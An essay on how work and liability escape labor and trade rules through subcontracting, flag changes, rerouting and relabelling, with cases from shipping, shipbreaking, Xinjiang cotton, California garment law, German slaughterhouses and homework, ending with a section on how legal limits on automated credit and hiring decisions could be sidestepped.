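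Many shipping groups also put each vessel in a separate company that owns nothing else. Lenders like this arrangement, and it protects the rest of the fleet if one ship causes an accident. It can also hide a ship's real owner. The tanker *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in 1999, belonged to a Maltese company owned by two Liberian companies, with an Italian shipowner behind them.

When a single-ship company stops paying its crew, its only asset may be an old ship with other debts against it, and the people who profited from the ship may be hard to identify or sue. The International Transport Workers' Federation, a group of unions, counted 3,133 seafarers abandoned on 312 ships in 2024. Since 2017, an international rule has required insurance that covers up to four months of an abandoned seafarer's wages and the journey home.

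### Inspections in port

That insurance rule is part of the Maritime Labour Convention, a treaty the ILO adopted in 2006 that took effect in 2013. The treaty sets minimum standards for contracts, pay, rest, food, cabins and medical care. The flag state has the main duty to enforce them, but any country that has ratified the treaty may also inspect foreign ships in its ports, a practice called port-state control. Inspectors can detain a ship if conditions endanger the crew or if it has broken the rules seriously or repeatedly.

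Under the treaty, ships from countries that have not ratified it must not get more favorable treatment than ships from countries that have. So an owner gains little by choosing a flag outside the treaty if the ship needs to unload in a country that has ratified it, at a port such as Rotterdam. This may help explain why countries with large open registries joined, including Liberia, which was the first to ratify.

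Port authorities in Europe and Canada coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum. In the labor treaty's first year, they recorded 3,447 labor deficiencies, 7.4 percent of all deficiencies. They detained 113 ships at least partly because of them, 17.4 percent of all detentions. Unpaid wages were among the most common grounds. The figures show that inspectors used their new power, but not whether conditions improved, because nobody had inspected ships against the same standards before.

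Open registries also differ a good deal in their inspection records. Lloyd's List reported that in 2025 Liberia, the largest, was still on the top-tier "white lists" of both the Paris agreement and its Asia-Pacific counterpart. Those lists rank registries on their ships' overall safety records, not on labor conditions alone. Meanwhile, tankers carrying sanctioned oil have been moving to small and sometimes fake registries. Port-state control can do little about a ship that never visits a strict port.

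### The last voyage

A ship bound for the scrapyard does not have to visit a strict port again. Workers in South Asia break up old ships on tidal beaches, where falling steel, explosions and toxic materials injure and kill them. In 2025, 214 of the 321 ships scrapped worldwide, making up 85 percent of the tonnage, went to Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, according to NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025* (2026). The campaign group counted 11 deaths and at least 62 injuries. Another 49 ships went to Turkey and 14 to yards in the European Union (The Maritime Executive's *NGO Shipbreaking Platform Reports on 2025 and Calls for More Regulation*).

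Since the end of 2018, EU law has required ships flying an EU country's flag to be scrapped at yards on an approved list, none of which are in South Asia. An owner can avoid this rule by changing the ship's flag. Usually the owner sells the ship to a cash buyer, a trader who pays up front, registers it cheaply under a new flag for its last voyage and resells it to a yard.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a ship contains 10,000 tons of steel. An approved yard offers $300 a ton and a beach yard offers $450, so the beach yard would pay $1.5 million more. If the intermediary and the new flag cost $100,000, the owner gains $1.4 million by selling to the beach yard. The fine for breaking the EU rule hardly matters in such a sale, because the rule no longer covers the ship when it reaches the beach.

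The gas carrier *Seapeak Asia* switched from the Spanish flag to the Bahamian flag in September 2025, then to the flag of St. Kitts and Nevis in December. It then went to a beach yard at Chattogram, Bangladesh. Local sources told NGO Shipbreaking Platform that two workers died as the ship came ashore. The group believes the flag changes were meant to avoid the EU rule. The ship's owner, Seapeak, belongs to an American private equity firm, so a rule based on the owner's nationality might not have brought the ship under EU law either.

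Most of the ships scrapped on South Asian beaches are not there because of leakage from the EU rule. Chinese owners sent 21 in 2025, more than owners from any other country, and many of the ships had never flown an EU flag. Cheap end-of-life flags also predate the rule. Maritime Professional's *Shipbreaking Practices in 2015 Reveal Appalling Record* described the use of cash buyers and listed St. Kitts and Nevis as a typical end-of-life flag. Calculating a leakage rate would require knowing how many EU-flagged ships would have gone to approved yards if they had been unable to change flags.

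The Hong Kong Convention, a treaty that applies to the yards as well as the ships, took effect in June 2025. BIMCO (2026), a shipowners' association, calls it a turning point and says that yards across South Asia are improving. NGO Shipbreaking Platform replies that the standard is too low, since the yard that took the *Seapeak Asia* was authorized under the convention. The group counted nine deaths in 2024, and its *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2024* reports that 255 ships were scrapped in South Asia that year. The rise to 11 deaths in 2025 could easily be chance, and the convention was in force for only half of that year.

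### The ban on goods from Xinjiang

A country can also block imports made with forced labor instead of trying to regulate foreign employers. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force in the United States since June 2022, presumes that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involved forced labor. Importers can bring such goods in only with clear and convincing evidence that no forced labor was involved. The law treats a shirt sewn in Vietnam from Xinjiang cotton the same as one sewn in China, so sending the cotton through Vietnam helps importers avoid the law only if customs officers cannot trace it.

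The goods can escape the ban by reaching the United States through another country or by going to buyers elsewhere. Suppose American importers stop buying $100 million of forced-labor goods directly, but $20 million of them still arrive through Vietnam. American purchases then fall by $80 million. If other countries buy an extra $60 million, the leakage rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75.

China's direct exports of cotton and cotton products to the United States fell after the American restrictions on Xinjiang cotton. *Tracing Sanctions through the Value Chain* (Maystadt, Tsang and Van Biesebroeck, 2026) compares Chinese exports before and after the restrictions. Exports that continued fell by 19 percent, and others stopped altogether, which accounted for a further 4 percent decline. The drop was largest for the Chinese provinces that used the most Xinjiang cotton, which is good evidence that the restrictions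 caused it.

The indirect trade seems to have changed much less. If the restrictions had reached cotton in clothes made in other countries, American imports should have fallen most from the countries that buy the most Chinese cotton. Maystadt and colleagues found only a very weak link between the fall in imports and these cotton purchases. Carlson and Weaver (2022) had expected this problem in *Disentangling the Knot*. They estimated that American imports containing Xinjiang cotton had been falling since 2018, well before the act, but that clothes from third countries probably remained a significant route.

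Sheng Lu's *How Has the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) Affected U.S. Apparel Import?* (2024) seems to contradict this. Lu found that the act reduced cotton clothing imports from China by about 350 million square meters of fabric a year, and that imports from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Central America fell too. But the data were annual and ended in 2023, so they covered at most two years with the act in force. Demand was also weak then. Vietnam's clothing and footwear makers had cut nearly 90,000 jobs as orders slowed, according to Inquirer Business' *World’s apparel, sneakers hub Vietnam struggles* (2023). But the same report found that the act had hit Vietnam harder than any other clothing exporter.

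Laboratory tests can detect Xinjiang cotton that doesn't appear in the paperwork. Researchers tested 822 products between February 2023 and March 2024 and found traces of it in 19 percent, The Business of Fashion reported. Of the products that tested positive, 57 percent were labeled as purely American in origin.

Other industries split their production by market. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, the largest Chinese makers of solar panels set up separate lines to supply the United States, using non-Chinese polysilicon, the raw material for solar cells. Their other lines can still use polysilicon from Xinjiang. The region's share of world capacity for solar-grade polysilicon fell from about 41 percent in 2021 to 24.8 percent in 2025, but its own capacity increased because world capacity grew by much more than two-thirds.

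Tomato paste shows a similar division between markets. BBC tests found Chinese tomatoes in paste sold as Italian in Britain and the European Union, but in none of the Italian paste tested in the United States. By contrast, Maystadt and colleagues found that the American restrictions reduced imports of Chinese cotton goods into the EU as well as the United States, even though the EU had no ban, probably because European firms feared for their reputations.

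None of this shows that fewer people in Xinjiang work under coercion. Government agencies there reported more than 3 million transfers of workers in 2023, significantly more than in 2022. CSIS also describes companies that sold or closed their Xinjiang plants. Some of these plants kept operating under new owners or names and supplied their former owners.

### Enforcement and rerouting in 2026

American customs officers stopped a record 1,945 shipments under the act in January 2025 but only 14 that July, according to The Capitol Forum. Cotton tests suggest that the problem grew that year. Retail Gazette's *The invisible cotton problem returning to global supply chains* reports that 13 percent of about 1,000 garments tested in 2025 contained material from prohibited or restricted regions, up from 6 percent in 2024.

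Oritain, the company that ran the tests, also reported at least one such result for 90 percent of the 40 brands, up from 64 percent. A small share of positive garments can produce a high figure for brands. With about 25 garments tested per brand, even a 6 percent rate spread at random would give nearly four brands in five at least one positive result. Oritain sells these tests, and garments intended for countries without a ban could legally contain the cotton.

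Weaker enforcement may have contributed to the increase, but tariffs changed trade routes at the same time. After the United States raised tariffs in April 2025, imports from China fell, while the combined total from China, Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand, India and Mexico stayed level. The Capitol Forum thinks Chinese goods were probably going through the other five countries to avoid the tariffs. If so, the tariffs rather than the labor rule caused the rerouting, although Xinjiang cotton could take the same routes. Some importers may also have switched to goods made in those five countries.

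Enforcement recovered somewhat in 2026. In July the government added 43 companies to its list of banned suppliers, bringing the total to 187 (*US bars imports from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor* (2026)), and in October it added three genomics companies. But tracing goods has become harder. In August China banned dealings with six American organizations, including firms that trace cotton and audit factories, according to Textalks' *China sanctions six US traceability and due-diligence groups*. One of the six was Applied DNA Sciences, which had helped run the tests on 822 products.

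The United States has also begun to press other countries to close the indirect routes. A June report by its trade office found that firms avoid the act by having Chinese materials made into finished goods elsewhere (Mayer Brown's *USTR Makes Forced Labor Findings in Section 301 Investigation* (2026)). That summer the United States imposed tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent on 60 economies for failing to keep out forced-labor goods. At least a dozen governments have adopted import bans since March, including those of Vietnam, Cambodia and Indonesia, according to CSIS's *A Global Forced Labor Import Regime Is Emerging*. If Vietnam enforced its ban, Xinjiang cotton would have trouble reaching Vietnamese sewing factories. But governments that passed these laws to avoid a tariff may not spend much on enforcing them, and the tariffs face a legal challenge.

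The EU's own ban does not apply until December 14, 2027. American customs lets importers send detained goods to another country instead of proving where they came from. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 45 percent of the companies with a shipment stopped under the act said they had done so.

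## Rules that follow the work to whoever does it

The American ban on goods from Xinjiang covers a shirt made with Xinjiang cotton, no matter who sewed it or where. Attaching a rule to the product is one legal answer to leakage. Lawmakers can also extend a law to the places where the work has gone, as Britain did with workshops in 1867. They can forbid the arrangement that lets work escape the law, as American officials did with the homework bans at issue in *Gemsco v. Walling*. Or they can impose joint liability, which lets workers claim their wages from the company that ordered the goods.

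| Remedy | What it changes | Where the new boundary falls |
|---|---|---|
| Widen coverage | More workplaces or workers come under the law | Between employees and the self-employed |
| Forbid the arrangement | The lead firm must employ the workers itself | Between the tasks and firms in the ban and all others |
| Joint liability | The lead firm owes any wages its subcontractor fails to pay | Between companies that count as lead firms and those that do not |
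| Attach the rule to the product | Nobody may ship or sell goods made in breach of the rule | Between markets that apply the rule and those that do not |

### When joint liability should work

The argument for joint liability has four premises:

1. The lead firm knows how its subcontractors treat their workers, or can find out.
2. It has enough money to pay what they owe.
3. It is within reach of the court.
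4. It expects to pay more in claims than it saves by ordering too cheaply.

If all four are true, a lead firm that wants the goods does best to pay a price that covers lawful wages and check that the workers receive them.

The workshop that sewed 2,500 polo shirts shows how the last premise can fail. Each shirt requires 80 cents for legal wages and 40 cents for rent, power and thread, so the workshop can't lawfully charge less than $1.20, even at no profit. If a lead firm pays only $1.00, it saves $500 on the order. After covering rent, power and thread, the owner keeps 10 cents a shirt and pays the workers 50 cents, which is 30 cents less than their legal wages, or $750 less over the whole order.

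If the workers were certain to claim the money from the lead firm and win, the low price would cost the firm $250 more than it saved. If only one such order in three led to a successful claim, the firm would pay an average of $250 per order and still come out $250 ahead. The firm would lose money on the low price only if the chance of a successful claim exceeded 500 ÷ 750, or 67 percent.

Penalties lower that figure. The order takes about 833 hours, or roughly two weeks' work for ten people. If the firm also owed each worker a $200 penalty, a successful claim would cost it $2,750, and the low price would stop being profitable once the chance of a claim exceeded 18 percent. Making it easier to claim also helps, because workers who fear dismissal, or who don't know whose shirts they are sewing, will rarely claim anything.

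The first premise is more plausible for the price a lead firm pays than for where the work is done. The firm can time someone sewing a sample, multiply by the minimum wage and see that $1.00 is too little. It is harder to learn that a supplier has passed the order to an unlisted workshop. Caro and colleagues could predict this well only from the supplier's past record. Liability that applies whether or not the lead firm knew gives the firm a reason to keep such a record.

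Lead firms usually have more money than workshops, which often have none by the time a claim succeeds. But a company can arrange to own very little, as shipping groups do when they put each vessel in a separate company. A lead firm can also make its supplier promise to reimburse it for any claims. If the supplier is a solvent middleman, this passes the cost, and the reason to check on the workers, to the middleman. The lead firm keeps both if the supplier is a workshop without assets, because the workshop can't pay.

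The court must also be able to collect. Collecting is easy if a brand has shops in the same state and much harder if it sells online from abroad. Port-state control avoids the problem by detaining the ship instead of pursuing its owner.

### California's clothing brands

California has twice imposed joint liability on the clothing industry. Under a 1999 law, AB 633, anyone "engaged in garment manufacturing" who hired another firm had to guarantee the minimum wage and overtime pay of that firm's employees, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

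This guarantee reached only one step down the supply chain. If a brand hired a manufacturer that then hired a sewing shop, the manufacturer guaranteed the shop's wages, but the brand guaranteed only the wages of the manufacturer's own staff. A brand could also argue that it was not engaged in manufacturing. In 2017 the *Los Angeles Times* described how the clothing chain Forever 21 avoided paying workers' claims by buying through middlemen and maintaining that it was a retailer.

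Workers had trouble even when the guarantee applied, because AB 633 lacked an efficient way to decide their claims, according to *State Joint Employer Liability Laws and Pro Se Back Wage Claims*. In 2020, supporters of a bill to close the loophole said that garment workers paid by the piece earned an average of $5.15 an hour (Barnes & Thornburg, *Big Changes to California's Garment Industry Possible*). California's minimum wage was then at least $12.

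That bill failed, but a similar one, SB 62, passed the next year and took effect in January 2022. It makes any company that contracts for garment manufacturing a "brand guarantor", even if the firm it hires passes the sewing to someone else. Epstein Becker Green's *California Becomes First State to Ban Piece Rate Pay for Garment Workers* explains that the brand shares liability for the full amount of unpaid wages and for the workers' legal fees. Workers must claim through the state's Labor Commissioner. If they can identify the brand, for example from a label, the law presumes the brand is liable unless it proves otherwise.

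SB 62 also banned most piece rates. An employer who still pays by the piece owes each worker $200 per pay period, according to the Daily Journal's *California fashion compliance enters a new era*. The ban removes the need to work out whether a piece rate adds up to the minimum wage, which American homework inspectors were unable to do. But an employer can still underpay by recording 30 hours for someone who worked 50.

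There is little evidence yet on how well the law works. In 2022, its first year, federal investigators looked at more than 50 contractors and manufacturers in Southern California. They found that 80 percent had broken federal wage law and that 32 percent still paid by the piece. One contractor paid as little as $1.58 an hour. Brands had little time to respond before these investigations, and the investigators did not measure how many workers later recovered their wages. There seem to be no public totals for the claims that have reached brands or for what brands have paid.

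Hyde (2026), in *California*, calls this form of liability unique in the world, but Australia has a similar rule. Since 2012, Australians who sew clothes at home have been able to claim unpaid wages from companies further up the supply chain, except from retailers that have no right to supervise the work.

SB 62 has its own limits. A shop that buys another brand's finished stock is not liable, because it has not contracted for manufacturing. Sewing contractors must register with the state, as the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Garment Work in California* explains, but the worst ones might not register. Brands can also place orders in Texas or Mexico. Los Angeles had been losing clothing jobs for decades before SB 62, so a further decline would not by itself show that the law had driven work away.

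### Germany's slaughterhouses

Germany banned large slaughterhouses from using subcontractors to kill and cut up animals on their premises. The subcontractors brought in workers, mostly from eastern Europe, who in 2018 often made up more than half of a plant's workforce. Before the ban, the industry had promised to improve these workers' conditions, and a 2017 law had made meat companies liable for their subcontractors' social insurance contributions. Neither did much good, according to the official evaluation of the ban, *Die Evaluation nach § 8 des Gesetzes zur Sicherung von Arbeitnehmerrechten* (Sommer, Karb and colleagues, 2024).

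After severe outbreaks of COVID-19 in the plants, parliament required meat companies to employ their own workers for slaughtering, cutting and processing from January 2021. From April it also barred temporary agency workers from slaughtering and cutting, but meat processors could use a few of them under a union agreement until April 2024. Sommer and colleagues argue that without the limits on agency work, subcontractors might have become agencies and carried on as before.

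The companies hired nearly all the subcontracted workers in these core tasks. The industry's own workforce grew by 23,059 people in 2021, or about 18 percent, according to *Neue Arbeitswelt in der Fleischindustrie* (Erol and Schulten, 2025), a study for a foundation linked to the trade unions. Subcontractors' share of the industry's work fell from about 21 percent in 2019 to 5 percent in 2021. The remaining subcontracted work was in tasks such as cleaning and logistics, where subcontracting is still legal.

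Neither study found a lasting fall in production. Sales dropped in 2021, but China had stopped buying German pork because of African swine fever. Some former subcontractors took on meat work in the Netherlands, but there is no sign that German production moved with them, which would have been leakage.

Pay improved less clearly. Average hourly wages rose, though not significantly faster than before the ban. The share of the industry's full-time workers on low pay, meaning less than two-thirds of the national median, fell from 55 percent in 2019 to 46.5 percent in 2022. Among foreign workers it fell from 72.5 to 55.1 percent. About half of each decline came in 2020, before the ban took effect, although some companies had begun hiring their subcontracted workers by then. Germany also raised its minimum wage to €12 in October 2022, which probably explains part of the later decline.

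Working hours changed much more. In 2019 inspectors in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had found 5,863 breaches of the working-time law in meat plants, including some days of more than 16 hours. Erol and Schulten found that excessive hours had ended at every plant they studied. They chose only plants with works councils, elected bodies that represent employees, so the law may have worked better there than elsewhere. But Sommer and colleagues, who studied 49 businesses, also found that illegal hours had largely stopped.

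The ban may be only part of the reason for this. The same law required companies to record working hours electronically, including the time workers spend washing and changing clothes. Before that, subcontractors often kept handwritten records that inspectors believed to be false. The share of inspections that led to proceedings over the minimum wage rose from 8.8 percent in 2020 to 11.4 percent in 2022, probably because the electronic records made underpayment easier to prove. Direct employment made electronic recording easier to introduce, since companies could extend the time clocks they already used for their own staff.

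Social Europe's *Germany's Subcontracting Ban in the Meat Industry* (2025) says the law "drastically improved working conditions". That is fair for hours and sick pay, but too strong for wages and for injuries, which fell only slightly.

Nearly half of the plants in Erol and Schulten's study gave the former subcontracted workers they hired worse contracts than existing staff. At some, these workers had 24 days of vacation instead of 30, or worked 48 hours a week instead of 40.

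The share of new hires in the meat industry on fixed-term contracts rose from 42.7 percent in 2020 to 58.8 percent in 2023, while it fell slightly in the economy as a whole. Erol and Schulten suspect that companies were replacing one kind of flexible labor with another. But some of the increase may reflect insecure work that already existed and was missing from the earlier figures, because subcontractors' hires had often not been counted as meat industry jobs.

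### Avoiding the German ban

Butchers' businesses with fewer than 50 people may still use subcontractors. Parliament excluded sales staff and apprentices from the count but included subcontracted workers, so a company can't qualify by replacing employees with contractors, as Indian factories could under the dismissal rules. Small butchers had rarely used subcontractors, because they need skilled people who can do many jobs. Sommer and colleagues concluded that the exemption was justified and had caused no sizable new problems.

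A few companies tried to exploit it. Some producers of döner kebab meat showed forged master craftsman's certificates to customs officers, who enforce the ban, to pass as traditional butchers. In another case, an officer suspected that workers contracted for technical maintenance were really cutting meat. A year later he found them employed there as butchers. He thought more frequent inspections and the prospect of a €30,000 fine had persuaded the company to hire them, but he could not prove what work they had done before.

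Officers found banned subcontracting at 14 meat companies in 2021, 12 in 2022 and four from January to April 2023. The numbers are small for such a large industry, but they include only companies that officers caught.

Unions and advice centers said that a company doing several kinds of work could also escape the ban by claiming that meat was not its main business. Sommer and colleagues found no company doing this, but they had recruited businesses from a list of companies registered in the meat industry. They pointed out that a company avoiding the law this way would not be on the list and would be unlikely to volunteer. Their study is good evidence that known slaughterhouses obeyed the ban, but much weaker evidence about companies on the edge of the industry.

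Former subcontractors found new business as recruiters, landlords and interpreters for the people they had once employed. One union official estimated they still handled about three-quarters of recruitment. Poland's labor inspectorate said a minority of recruiters gave workers false or inadequate information, and some people did not know they were going to a meat plant. The ban did not cover recruitment, so the subcontractors kept some of their power over workers before they arrived at the plant, but the meat company was responsible for wages and hours once they were there.

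Meat companies challenged the ban as a violation of their freedom to run their businesses. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2026), rejected the challenge in January and held that the restriction was justified.

Türkiye imposed a similar ban on its public sector in December 2017 and gave public institutions six months to hire the outsourced workers on their sites. Aytun, Gürer and Taymaz found in *Worker- and Firm-Level Effects of an Outsourcing Ban* that the workers who moved gained higher wages and more secure jobs. But a government can pay the extra wages from taxes, unlike a meat company in a competitive market.

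### Hot goods

The American hot goods rule, part of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, forbids anyone to ship or sell goods across state lines if the workers who made them did not receive the minimum wage or overtime. The child labor version covers everything a workplace ships within 30 days of illegally using child labor, even goods that no child worked on. When the Department of Labor finds a violation, it can ask a federal court to stop the shipment.

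Suppose a contractor in Los Angeles has sewn $150,000 worth of dresses and underpaid its workers by $8,000. The brand did not employ the workers and may not have known they were underpaid, but it has promised the dresses to a department store by Friday. If missing the delivery would cost more than $8,000, the brand is better off paying the wages itself to get the dresses released. Because the pressure comes from the value of the goods, it can work even where the fine is small and the contractor has no money.

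The rule still applies when goods change owners. In *Citicorp Industrial Credit v. Brock* (1987), a lender had taken clothes from manufacturers that went out of business without paying workers for their final weeks. The Supreme Court held that the lender could not ship the clothes either.

In the 1990s the Department got clothing manufacturers to monitor their contractors by threatening to stop shipments. Weil later found that the most strictly monitored contractors in Los Angeles had far fewer minimum wage violations. That may be partly because careful manufacturers chose better contractors.

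The rule has several limits:

- Inspectors have to find the violation before the goods leave. Once a customer has taken a dress home, it is no longer covered.
- Only the Department can ask a court to stop a shipment. Workers cannot.
- A buyer is protected if it relied in good faith on the producer's written assurance that the goods were lawfully made.
- The wage and child labor standards stop at the border, so a shirt sewn in Bangladesh is never "hot" under this law, however little the workers earned.

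The pressure that makes the rule effective can also make it unfair. In 2012 the Department threatened to hold up blueberries from several Oregon farms that it accused of paying less than the minimum wage. The growers settled quickly because the fruit would have rotted while they argued. A federal court later threw out the settlements with two growers because the Department had put them under too much pressure, and the Department returned the money.

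California gives farmworkers a related remedy, a lien on the crop, which is a legal claim against the harvest for their unpaid wages. The California Department of Industrial Relations reported that a lien helped eleven people who picked moringa in the Coachella Valley in May 2026 recover nearly $10,000, and that payments began in June. That is about $900 each for two weeks' work. New Zealand's label for clothes made at home also tied a rule to the product, but it gave the workers no claim to the clothes.

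### Recognizing homeworkers

The ILO's Home Work Convention of 1996 extends labor protections to homeworkers instead of banning their work. It asks governments to promote equal treatment of homeworkers and other wage earners "as far as possible". Equal treatment covers pay, safety, social security, maternity protection, training, the minimum working age, protection against discrimination and the right to form unions. An accompanying non-binding recommendation says that where a firm uses an intermediary, both should be liable for the homeworkers' pay.

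Few governments have accepted these duties. By early 2021, a quarter of a century after the ILO adopted the convention, only ten of its 187 member states had ratified it, most of them in Europe. But ratification doesn't fully measure the convention's influence. Thailand passed its own law to protect homeworkers in 2010 without ratifying the convention, after a long campaign by the organization HomeNet Thailand.

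Homeworkers' organizations helped bring about the convention. The best known is the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA), a trade union founded in Ahmedabad, India, in 1972. Its members include women who roll beedis and sew clothes at home, many of whom could not take a factory job because of children, custom or distance. A ban on working at home would take away their income, while recognition would give them an identity card, a record of who employs them and a claim to the minimum wage. The U.S. Department of Labor made a similar argument for its homework certificates in 1984.

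American garment unions took the opposite view because their members worked in factories and competed with home workers. SEWA's position is stronger where there are few factory jobs, as in much of India.

Recognition does not solve the problems that American inspectors faced in the 1930s and 1940s. Equal piece rates would still leave slower homeworkers below the minimum wage, and enforcing the convention's minimum working age depends on inspectors being able to see inside the home.

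The convention also excludes homeworkers who are independent enough to count as self-employed under national law. India's beedi trade shows how employers can use that distinction. A 1966 law covered people who rolled beedis at home from materials an employer supplied. Some traders responded by "selling" the tobacco and leaves to the rollers and "buying" back the finished beedis. The women rolling the beedis did the same work for the same traders, but the traders could now say they had no employees.

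### Does every remedy open a new gap?

Critics object that each of these remedies only moves the boundary, and that work will cross the new one as it did the old one. They are right that the boundary only moves, because every rule has one. Whether work crosses the new boundary depends on how much it costs employers to move it across.

Beedi traders only had to describe the same exchange as a sale to avoid the rules. Companies could avoid California's 1999 law by adding one contract with a middleman. These are the clearest cases in which a remedy created a loophole that companies then used.

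Avoiding the German ban is more expensive because a slaughterhouse needs a nearby supply of animals and a costly building. The law also requires a single owner to run the whole operation, so a company can't avoid the ban by selling only the cutting room to a subcontractor. That may be why officers found so few violations, although companies that do only some meat work could avoid the ban more cheaply.

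The hot goods rule leaves a large gap because it does not cover imports. Most American clothing production has moved abroad, but it would have done so without the rule because foreign wages are low. So few countries have ratified the Home Work Convention that its effect on leakage is unknown. It is too early to say whether brands have found a way around SB 62.

Governments can close a gap after companies find it, but some take much longer than others. Germany's 2021 law required an evaluation, which researchers had finished by the end of 2023. California took 22 years to replace the guarantee that brands had learned to avoid.

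## Limits on AI decisions: contractors, software vendors and shell companies

A lender barred from letting software refuse loans can buy a credit score from another company and have an employee sign the refusal. This would change little besides the paperwork, as when the beedi traders kept the same exchange but called it a sale.

Some researchers want limits on delegation to AI, meaning the use of AI systems for decisions or work that people used to handle. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system seized power. Firms that delegate more to AI may outcompete those that keep people in charge, so a firm that holds back alone could lose business without changing the outcome. A rule that applied to every firm would remove that disadvantage. American factory owners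 wanted industrial homework, or paid manufacturing work done at home, banned in the 1930s for the same reason.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The case for a common rule requires only that AI be cheaper than people for some decisions and that customers be unwilling to pay extra for a human to make them.

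### Rules at the end of 2026

Existing rules have the narrower aim of protecting individuals from unfair or unexplained decisions. None of those in the table limits the total amount of work a firm may hand over to AI.

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR | No decision with serious effects on a person may rest solely on automated processing, with three exceptions | May 2018 |
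| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audits and notices for some hiring and promotion software | July 2023 |
| EU AI Act, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | Human oversight, record-keeping and other safeguards | December 2, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for AI built into regulated products | The same | August 2, 2028 |

The AI Act's duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that postponed them took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists the later dates.

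Article 22 allows a fully automated decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the article. An early draft from the member states dropped that change, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights group EDRi. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own.

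### When a limit on AI would leak

Work escaped labor law through contractors and exemptions. Decisions could escape limits on AI in the same way if four things were true:

1. The rule binds a defined kind of firm or act, such as a decision made without a person.
2. A firm can cheaply pass the decision to someone outside that definition, or relabel it.
3. The firm can still use the result.
4. The law does not attribute the result back to the firm.

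The first premise is true of every rule in the table. The second and third look more plausible for AI than they were for silk. Unlike cloth woven in homes, a credit score from another company reaches the bank in seconds and is no worse than one the bank produces itself. So most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which two courts have considered.

Even if all four premises hold, an outsourced AI decision is leakage only if the rule caused the firm to outsource it. Companies bought credit scores and hiring software long before anyone limited their use.

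The supply response has no obvious counterpart in AI, because no family depends on wages that software earns. If a limit lowers what companies will pay for automated decisions, sellers have less reason to offer them, so a rate above 1 is unlikely to arise in this way. Strict enforcement also does less damage than the dismissals in Bangladesh did. A lender that switches off a scoring system may lose money, and some borrowers may wait longer or pay more, but no household loses the income it needs for food.

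### A credit score from outside

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and supplies the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in court documents, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but called the details a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

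That answer would have left her with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could explain the score but said it had not made the decision, and the lender that made the decision generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score was an automated decision if the score played a "determining role" in whether a bank granted credit. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was low. The judges warned that treating the score as mere preparation would risk "circumventing Article 22" of the GDPR. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the scoring agency as well as the lender.

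The judgment is strong evidence against the fourth premise, at least in Europe. It is not evidence of leakage, because SCHUFA was in business for decades before the GDPR. Similarly, the Sheffield file cutters' rented benches were an old custom that happened to fall outside a newer law.

The ruling also changed the scope of Article 22, which now covers a score that determines the outcome but may not cover one that merely informs it. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* points out that the difference depends mainly on what lenders do with the score. The CJEU left the German court to establish how much weight the score had carried in OQ's case.

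### An employee who always agrees

A lender could try to stay on the right side of this boundary by having an employee approve each refusal. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a year and pays its loan officers €40 an hour. Reviewing each application for 30 minutes would cost €200,000, compared with about €3,300 if officers spent 30 seconds confirming the software's answer. The bank could then say that a person made the decisions, even though the 30-second reviews would change hardly any of them.

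Something like this may have happened in American health insurance, where many states require a doctor to review certain claim denials. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process used simple sorting rather than AI.

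A regulator can check for this more easily than a 1940s inspector could check a homeworker's hours, because software can record how long each review took and how often the reviewer disagreed. If the software recommends 1,000 refusals and the staff reverse three, the software is probably deciding, though the staff might have refused nearly all of those applicants anyway. To find out, the bank could give staff a random sample of applications without the software's scores and compare the results.

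Such a check is possible only if somebody keeps the records. The AI Act will require firms to keep logs for high-risk systems, normally for at least six months. For systems used in credit and hiring, this requirement will not apply before December 2027.

The act also exempts software in a listed field from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. The exemption never applies to software that profiles people. The CJEU considered SCHUFA's scoring to be profiling, so the exemption should not help credit agencies much.

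### *Mobley v. Workday*

The American company Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success, and sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability. He argues that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes that he does not allege that Workday was his employer.

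The Workday case tests whether a company that supplies software for screening job applicants is responsible for the results, along with the employer that uses it. The employer normally remains responsible for how it hires, whoever wrote the software. The case does not involve evading a ban on AI, because American discrimination law does not limit automation. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 1, 2026, a Connecticut law has expressly barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

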